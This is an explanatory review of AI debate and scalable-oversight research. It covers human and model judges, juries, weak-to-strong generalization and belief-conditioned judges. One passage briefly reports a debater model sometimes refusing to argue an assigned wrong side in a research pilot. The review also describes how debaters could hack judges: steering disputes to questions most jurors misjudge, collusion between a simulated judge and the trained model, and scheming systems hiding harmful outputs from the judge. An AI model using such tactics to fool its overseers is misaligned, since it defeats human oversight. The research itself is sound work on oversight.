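The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows where these assumptions would matter in practice. A simulated judge, S, decides the training debates in place of people, H. The argument that the trained system is mostly honest therefore needs two separate claims about error:

- People's systematic errors are limited when compared with reality.
- The simulated judge's systematic errors are limited when compared with people.

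The errors can add up. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and S disagrees with them on another 3%, S can be wrong on up to 5%. The authors are unsure how low the systematic error would need to be.

For the first claim, they suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check human verdicts against the truth. People who do well there might still fail on questions that nobody can check. For the second, they worry most about a simulated judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps colluding with the system being trained. Tests might show that the judge model isn't capable of this, but the authors are not sure that such an argument would work for very capable models.

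They restrict the system to AI research questions that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect less human bias there. They also suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They make worst-case assumptions about the remaining errors, since a scheming system might save its harmful outputs for cases the judge can't catch.

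### Juries

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed judging by a majority vote of randomly chosen people. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) return to the idea of using several judges in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also call urgently for solutions to judge hacking.

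Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a jury that decides by majority vote errs 10.4% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the jury's error rate stays at 20%.

*When consensus acquits* traces the usual theory of juries to Condorcet in 1785 and notes that it assumes jurors vote independently, so more votes for a verdict always count as stronger evidence. According to the paper, this ignores the possibility that someone has captured the judges. A unanimous verdict in a debate could likewise mean that one side has found a weakness the jurors share.

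Averages also hide the effect of steering, because some questions fool many more people than others. The table assumes that researchers draw the jurors at random from a large population after the debaters have chosen the question.

| Share of people who misjudge the question | One judge is wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
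| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |

A jury is more reliable than a single judge on questions that a minority of people get wrong, but less reliable once most people are wrong. If a debater can find a question that most people get wrong and steer the dispute to it, a larger jury is easier to fool. Diversity helps if it leaves fewer such questions, for example by combining people with different training so that most of them don't share the same mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* notes that few experiments have studied debates with several judges, and that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge during training is still an open problem.

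### Testing the assumptions on people

Most of these assumptions make predictions that researchers could test. The table lists findings that would count against them.

| Assumption about the judge | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| People answer every small question correctly | Most people give the same wrong answer to a question with a known answer |
| Each question has a fixed chance of a "yes" | The share of "yes" answers changes with the wording or the order of questions |
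| People can judge the last subclaim on its own | They change their verdict after reading the rest of the debate |
| The judge can check one step without error | People miss mistakes that researchers have planted in single steps |
| People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions | A slower, more expert panel overturns more than that fraction of their answers |
| Jurors err independently | Jurors get the same questions wrong more often than chance would predict |

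The choice of test questions matters as much as the number of people. Random questions would rarely reveal that H is wrong about 91. Researchers need questions that skilled debaters have chosen because they expect the judge to get them wrong, and they need a new set whenever the debaters improve.

Models of judges also need to represent whether people tend to err by accepting false claims or by rejecting true ones. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Suppose one judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. If half the claims are true, both are right 75% of the time, and under the theory they are equally able to tell true from false. But the first judge is four times as likely to accept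 a false claim.

The OpenAI experiments show how tests with people can refute an assumption. Obfuscated arguments arose in those debates, although nobody had designed the rules to produce them. Favourable results are harder to interpret, because an AI that has practised against the same judge over millions of debates might find a weak point that human debaters missed.

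## Weaker language models in place of people

Theorists can assume a judge who knows less than the debaters when they prove results about debate, but experimenters have to find or build one. In current research on scalable oversight, they usually use a language model with some handicap relative to the models it judges. The handicap represents whatever disadvantage people will have relative to more capable AI systems.

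| Handicap | What researchers do | Human limitation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Let the debaters read a source and show the judge only short quotes | People can't read everything the AI has read |
| Smaller model | Use a judge that is less capable than the debaters | People may know less and reason less well |
| No tools | Withhold ways of checking, such as software that confirms a quote is genuine | People often can't check a claim for themselves |
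| No step-by-step reasoning | Make the judge answer at once | People often judge quickly, without working through the problem |

Hiding a text from the judge reduces its knowledge, k in the formula v = f(x, k, q), but doesn't change its rule, f. Researchers can measure the effect by giving the same judge the full text and seeing how much better it does. A smaller model differs from the debaters in both knowledge and reasoning, and researchers can't remove that difference.

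### People judging stories they haven't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used only human judges, so its results are a useful standard for comparing models. Each judge got a hard question about a science-fiction story from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotes that software had verified. In the consultancy condition, the single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

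Judges could end a session or ask for another round. They stated how likely each answer was, and the researchers scored them by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops at once and gives both answers 50% scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong, so overconfidence is costly.

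Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant when people argued (p = 0.04), but not when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. The benefit of debate over consultancy therefore depends on how well the consultant can deceive the judge.

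The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project and the participants changed over time. The judges also had no strong prior opinions about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 judged claims about it and were also more accurate after debate (70.1%) than after consultancy (60.0%).

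### The same task for people and models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had both people and language models judge questions from QuALITY. Language models wrote all the arguments. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Each transcript had at most 900 words.

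The human judges were 21 paid annotators. The researchers had trained 30 and kept those who agreed with each other most and explained their verdicts best. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both people and the model by 28 percentage points over judging without help. The figure for people is approximate because their accuracy without help was measured in a separate experiment with 24 questions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised people's accuracy by 10 points and the model's by 22. A researcher with only the model's results would have expected debate's advantage over consultancy to be more than twice as large for people as it was.

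The model's larger gain came from its very poor performance under consultancy, where it scored 54% and guessing would have scored 50%. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Combined with its accuracy, that would mean it believed honest consultants 94% of the time and dishonest ones 86% of the time, so it could barely tell them apart, while people fairly often could. Michael added that debate still outperformed consultancy in later work, which used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters.

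As in the detective study, the stories may have been in the model's training data. Michael and colleagues considered this likely for GPT-4, but its 48% accuracy without help suggests that it couldn't use any such memory to answer the questions.

### Where human and model judges differed

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges, which favoured longer arguments, preferred answers in certain positions, were overconfident, and sometimes relied on unverified quotes after being told not to. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict but stayed more than 98% confident. People were underconfident when judging debates. To limit the biases, the researchers capped the length of arguments and ran every model judgement in both orders.

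Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript, but model judges did worse in debates where a model questioned the debaters.

Pooling verdicts helped people much more than it helped GPT-4-Turbo. Weighting people's votes by confidence raised their accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which removed more than half of their errors. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo removed only 19% of its errors. Under consultancy, pooling helped people but slightly reduced the model's accuracy. One likely reason is that the same model repeats its mistakes, while different people make different ones. Some of the human gain may also come from people reading different debates on the same question.

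Human and model judges may also find different debaters persuasive. Khan and colleagues used model judges' verdicts to give debaters Elo ratings, as in chess. Their versions of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 141, 79 and −60. These ratings imply that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates, a larger gap than between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. But human judges got very similar results with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters, and did better with GPT-4-Turbo. People never judged these models against each other, so this is only indirect evidence.

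Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. People also judged debates less accurately when the debaters were weaker. A model judge could therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a change in the debaters helps or harms accuracy, but a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Training a model to reason more like a person didn't make it a better judge. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from the human debates improved its judging when it learned only the correct answers, but worsened it when it learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

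The results also depend on the quote checker. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate under both debate and consultancy, since dishonest debaters could invent evidence more easily. Khan and colleagues expect that debate will need some kind of verifiable evidence to be useful.

### Beyond hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether these results extend to other gaps between judge and debater. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The other six covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions with images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The model arguing was usually Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models.

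Debate beat consultancy on every task. But compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, and even there the judge did better when it could read the text. On the other tasks, a judge somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. The success on QuALITY may therefore come more from debaters passing on missing information than from judges weighing arguments better.

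Letting the judge reason step by step had little effect on accuracy, so withholding that reasoning was a weak way to simulate a hurried human judge, at least in this study.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always believes the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 90%. But it also approves all the consultant's mistakes, so training on its verdicts would reward them.

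The researchers also tested this version, which they called open consultancy. The consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the first debater chose correctly, but much better when it chose wrongly.

Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, so the weak results on mathematics and logic may not apply to people. They suspect that the models were better prepared to answer questions directly than to judge debates, because training and benchmarks focus on direct answers. People have not had that training, and might gain more from hearing both sides of a debate.

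### A small model's labels for a large model

In weak-to-strong generalization, the weaker model provides training labels instead of judging arguments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that are much more capable than they are. The researchers, at OpenAI, followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its labels represent those of a human supervisor.
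2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, errors included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of test questions right, and the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. If it copies the small model exactly, it also gets 60%, and the PGR is zero.

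The large model nearly always did better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues explain that the supervisor doesn't have to teach the large model anything new, only to draw out what it already knows. The results varied a lot between tasks:

- **Language benchmarks:** across 22 datasets, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models.
- **Chess puzzles:** PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.
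- **Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer:** PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

The last task is the closest to RLHF and had the worst results. Its "correct answers" are human judgements, so a higher PGR there means that the large model predicts annotators better, including any systematic errors they make.

Burns and colleagues often improved the results by rewarding the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. No method worked on every task. The three steps have since become a standard procedure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also follows them.

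Khan and colleagues applied the same formula to debate, with the judge's unaided accuracy as the weak score and its accuracy with the full text as the ceiling. Their model judges recovered about 60% of the gap. For people, the figure is 70% if they would score 100% with the full text, and 97% if they would score 89%. By this measure, debate helped people more than it helped models.

### How a small model's errors differ from a person's

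The danger in weak-to-strong training is that the large model learns to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. With unlimited training data, it would reproduce the supervisor's errors perfectly. In the experiments, large models copied some of their supervisor's errors, but larger models agreed with those errors less often.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this could be misleadingly encouraging. The first is that human errors may be easier to imitate. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, whereas the models in the experiments may not have learned enough to predict a smaller model's mistakes. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about people could easily learn that annotators favour long answers, but a small model's errors may follow no pattern that the larger model has learned. The researchers add that people and small models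 may also differ more generally in the types of error they make.

The second reason is that the large model had learned from text written by people, which already included examples of human-level performance on these tasks. A future system may have knowledge that no person has written down, and this knowledge could be harder to draw out with weak labels. Burns and colleagues also warn that future systems may generalize quite differently from current ones.

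Later theoretical work suggests that the supervisor's quality still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the large model's errors and concludes that the weak model must generalize well and have well-calibrated confidence. It also warns against training the large model too long on weak labels. None of this shows how closely a small model's mistakes resemble those of a human supervisor.

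### When a critic helps a weak judge

The mixed results from Kenton and colleagues did not settle when debate helps a judge who can already see all the evidence. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate made no meaningful difference in experiments with small GPT-5 and Qwen models. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that it can help with a suitable pair of models.

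In one version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two can then reply to each other, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. The original problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics.

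The researchers score judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict. A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1 because it never identifies an incorrect solution. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

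| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
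| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight cases (the first four rows and the first row for code). For gpt-oss on mathematics, though, debate did better only because hearing the proposer defend its solution had made the judge worse. Debate did no better there than showing the judge the solution alone.

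In the original experiments on code and logic, debate helped when two conditions held:

- The critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Neither condition held where debate failed. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions in 67% to 82% of the reviewed transcripts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose criticism did not help the judge, so this advantage alone was not enough.

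When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later replies made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single independent critique may be enough when developers only need a verdict on each answer. They did not train models on these verdicts.

The June update makes the judge's contribution look smaller. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it reaches the right verdict, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes more mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the fall. But the update suggests that the judge is probably just accepting the critic's verdict much of the time, despite being told to check for itself, which would effectively make the critic the judge.

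A commenter objected that this isn't adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree, and compared the set-up to a grader with extra scaffolding. The researchers accept that it isn't adversarial. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding judges who give more balanced verdicts. The researchers replied that accuracy also rose in the five successful cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

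Eight combinations of models and tasks are too few to establish a general rule. In the code experiment with the larger Qwen pair, a simpler prompt cut the improvement from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have had similar blind spots. Because all the judges were models, the experiments can't show whether a person would check the critic's claims or defer to them.

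### Fast experiments and real expertise gaps

Researchers at Google DeepMind have said they use weaker models as judges mainly to iterate faster. They were training these judges to be better proxies for people. But they expected to use human judges when aligning a model for real use, and would want much more validation before relying on model judges there.

This division of labour makes sense if model judges fail in roughly the same places as people. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots at New York University that show how hard this is to test when the gap in expertise is large. People with no programming experience judged arguments about code. They saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was correct. One program counted the even and odd numbers below 12 that read the same in both directions, and the options were 4 and 6, or 10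 and 2.

Five people took part in each pilot, and they judged ten debates and ten consultancies in total. GPT-4-Turbo argued about easy programs in the first pilot, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones in the second.

| Pilot | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy programs, GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Harder programs, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |

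The samples are far too small to show that consultancy is better. The consultants could hardly fool the judges, which is more informative. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, which made the judge suspicious. Other judges looked for contradictions, and one worked through the program step by step. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to argue for a wrong answer or switched sides. It did so less often on harder programs, but the honest side made more mistakes on those.

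The judges could also search the web but rarely did. Some searched for the name of a variable, not realising that the programmer had made it up. People may therefore be unable to check a claim even when they have a tool for it, and a simulated judge with perfect access to the same tool wouldn't reproduce this difficulty.

The team dropped the project in this form but did not count it as evidence against debate, because their models could not exploit the judge's ignorance, as a valid test requires.

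They had considered an automated judge, but thought that a model that judges well would probably know programming too, and might answer from its own knowledge instead of relying on the arguments. A realistic stand-in would have to behave like an intelligent adult who knows nothing about code. Smaller models don't, because they usually know some programming and reason less well than such a person. Telling a capable model to act as a non-programmer doesn't remove its knowledge of programming.

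## Language models given a person's beliefs

People often come to a question believing something false, so a language model that knows the truth is a poor stand-in for them. Researchers try to fix this with belief conditioning, which makes the model judge as if it held a given belief or belonged to a given group. They use it to test whether debate can correct judges who start with false beliefs.

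### Three ways to give a model a belief

The simplest method is to state the belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. For example, a researcher might write that the judge believes nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The model still has information about Concorde, but has to answer as if it didn't.

Persona prompting adds demographic details such as religion, gender and politics to a language model's prompt. Researchers hope the model has learned how views vary with background and will infer the views the prompt leaves out.

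Persona capping works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Carro and colleagues (2026) compared it with the other two methods in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They wrote 20 personas. Ten, such as a physicist, seemed likely to hold true beliefs about science and technology. The other ten, such as someone afraid of flying, seemed likely to hold false ones.
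2. They had the model answer 50 science questions as each persona, using three different descriptions of it, which gave 150 responses per persona.
3. They averaged the activations over those responses and subtracted the average for the model's ordinary responses. After scaling, this gave a direction, v, that represents the persona.
4. While the model judged, they stopped its activations from falling below a minimum along that direction.

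The rule for the last step is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activations at one layer, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far they point towards the persona, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 3. If the activations measure 5, the rule changes nothing. If they measure 1, it adds 2v and brings them up to 3. The method requires access to the model's internals, so Carro and colleagues used it only on three small open models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma).

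To test each method, the researchers asked the model about a specific claim before any debate and counted how often its answer fitted the belief they had given it. The answers fitted 58% of the time with persona capping alone and 76% with a belief stated in the prompt. Using all three methods together raised this only to 79%, which was not significantly better than the stated belief alone.

Persona capping largely failed to give Llama and Qwen false beliefs, since both still chose the true statement more than 60% of the time. In Gemma, even the personas meant to hold true beliefs lowered accuracy from 72% to 62%, so the method probably damaged the model's knowledge. The choice of personas also reflects a guess about who holds false beliefs. Six of the ten false-belief personas are religious, although the beliefs in question concern subjects like supercomputers and nuclear fusion.

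### Model judges matched to real people

Rahman and colleagues matched model judges to individual people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 Americans, they selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Both groups judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

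OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite both reliable and misleading web pages. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after a session, across 448 sessions of each kind.

| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
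| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Sceptics and mainstream judges started out about equally accurate, so a person's general views on the pandemic were a poor predictor of how well they would judge a specific claim. The groups differed more in how they responded to a consultant. When a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 61% of sceptics' verdicts stayed correct, compared with 40% of mainstream judges' verdicts.

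Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from better or more practised judges. All 68 people did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

For the simulation, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's age, gender, politics, education, religion and other details, along with yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In one version, the debaters also saw this profile and could tailor their arguments to it.

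| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with persona, hidden from debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with persona, shown to debaters | 78.5% |

### Why higher accuracy can be a failure

Rahman and colleagues see the 78.5% accuracy as a sign that models with personas could help supervise advanced AI. That makes sense if the aim is to get correct verdicts, but the result is a failure if the aim is to predict what these people would decide, because the people were wrong 29.9% of the time and the models only 21.5%. Even if people also made every mistake the models made, the models would have missed more than a quarter of the human errors. A developer who tested debate on these simulated judges would therefore think it safer than it is.

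Agreement with human verdicts on individual claims is a better test of a simulation than accuracy. Under debate, GPT-4o's verdict matched the human verdict 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptics, adding their background and beliefs to the prompt lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%.

Some agreement is inevitable when both judges are usually right. If GPT-4o without a persona and the people had been right at their own rates but otherwise unrelated, they would have agreed 58% of the time:

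0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 0.58

The same calculation for GPT-4o with a persona gives a baseline of about 61%. The model beat the baseline by 10 points without a persona and by only 5 with one. Those margins could arise because some claims are easy for everyone, so they don't show that the model reasoned as the people did.

Personas did help under consultancy, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. A persona may matter more when the judge hears only one side and has to decide how much to trust it.

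It is also unclear whether the personas caused the gain in accuracy, because the prompts with personas included extra instructions. One was to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a web address. Another was to keep an "analytical and objective tone", which seems at odds with reproducing a person's prejudices.

### Giving judges a false belief

Carro and colleagues tied the belief much more closely to the question. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, so that anyone who held the false general belief would tend to choose the false specific statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never worked should doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and find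 it easier to believe that the government funded some research and gave up.

The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers analysed decisions from 507 people, each of whom judged a single topic, and more than 75,000 decisions from models. They asked people for their general belief but assigned one to most of the models, because models without one usually answered correctly. Both the people and the models chose between the specific statements before and after the session.

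The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people and from Claude Sonnet 4, the main model judge, which was given its general belief in the prompt.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People with the true belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| People with the false belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| All people | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Sonnet 4 with the true belief | 91.4 → 93.4 | 92.0 → 75.0 |
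| Sonnet 4 with the false belief | 13.1 → 8.1 | 11.0 → 21.0 |
| Sonnet 4, both beliefs | 52.3 → 50.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 |

After a debate, people with the false belief moved towards the truth, while Sonnet 4 moved further from it. Under consultancy, people moved further from the truth and Sonnet 4 moved towards it, because the model tended to follow whichever side it heard. A researcher with only the model's results would have concluded, contrary to the human results, that debate makes mistaken judges worse and that a single adviser corrects them.

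The small samples limit what these results can show. Debate's overall benefit for people was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it was measured in 92 people, and the changes within each belief group were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Sonnet 4's changes within each group under debate were not significant either. The people in the debate condition also started ten points below those in the consultancy condition, which gave them more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points higher, but chance could produce a gap that large in groups this small.

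Models apply an assigned belief much more rigidly than people apply their own. A person can believe that supersonic aircraft don't work and still vaguely remember a news story about Concorde. Before the session, 67% of people chose the specific statement that fitted their general belief, compared with 87% of models that had a belief stated in their prompt. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two model judges, one for each belief. The gap in accuracy between those with true and false beliefs was 27 to 32 percentage points for people and 62 to 66 for models.

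Confidence also differed between people and models. People became more confident after every kind of session, including consultancy, where their accuracy didn't improve. Among those who had read a debate, the more confident judges were more often right. Models with assigned beliefs generally became less confident after a debate, even when their accuracy rose. In the multi-judge experiments, models with a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they were wrong. An oversight method that gives more weight to confident judges could therefore work with people but fail with these models.

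### Models that did improve

Other models given stated beliefs gave different results. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly overall, and both corrected some of the judges with false beliefs.

| Model | Both beliefs | False belief only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 → 60.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 → 60.1 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5 → 52.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 → 53.8 | 6.1 → 7.6 |

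GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, when it had no assigned belief. With a false belief, it moved further from the truth, as Sonnet 4 did. Whether debate seems to help mistaken judges therefore depends on which model simulates them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human improvement, but it started at 3.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for people.

None of the small open models improved significantly under any method of conditioning. They also favoured whichever argument came first. Without any assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side went first and 42% when it went second. In models like this, the order effect could easily hide or mimic the effect of a belief. Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

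Carro and colleagues give several reasons for caution about the model results:

- **Prior knowledge.** The facts were probably in the models' training data. Without an assigned belief, models were right about 80% of the time before any debate, so a false belief had to compete with what they knew.
- **Conflicting instructions.** The prompt told the model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of the results may show how each model resolves that conflict.
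- **A narrow capability gap.** The commercial models were not much weaker than the debaters, so they are poor stand-ins for people who supervise a far more capable AI.

The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The questions needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning, so the human results may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Juries of people and juries of models

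Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. For people, they collected individual verdicts and later grouped them into 72 juries, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

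In a separate condition, people read a debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

The researchers built the model panels from three or seven copies of Sonnet 4. Judges with the true belief had a majority of one in half the panels, and those with the false belief had a majority of one in the rest. Panels of three voted correctly 95.5% of the time when most judges held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when most held the false one. Their overall accuracy of 53.8% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers distributed the beliefs. Panels of seven were not significantly better, which is unsurprising because the four extra judges were split evenly between the two beliefs.

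Requiring the panels to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view, whether or not it was right. The researchers also counted a panel as wrong if its judges never agreed. This happened in 4.1% of panels and could account for much of the drop.

When the researchers drew seven judges from five models and gave them varied demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of only Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, though the drop was not significant. The experiment did not separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using different personas. It also provides little evidence about judge hacking, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and did not look for claims that the jury would get wrong.

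### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, debate improved people's accuracy and consultancy did not. The results for models differed much more. Rahman and colleagues' personas made GPT-4o more accurate than people, while many of Carro and colleagues' conditioned models gained little or nothing from debate.

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. Rahman and colleagues tested personas only on GPT-4o, which also improved in the later study. If Carro and colleagues had used GPT-4o as their main judge, the two papers would look less contradictory.

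The two studies also differed in how closely the beliefs related to the questions. A persona that distrusts vaccines can still judge a claim about cloth masks on its merits, and the two groups of people in the COVID-19 study did about equally well. In the later study, the false general belief directly supported the false answer. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that the difference may reflect how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model knows.

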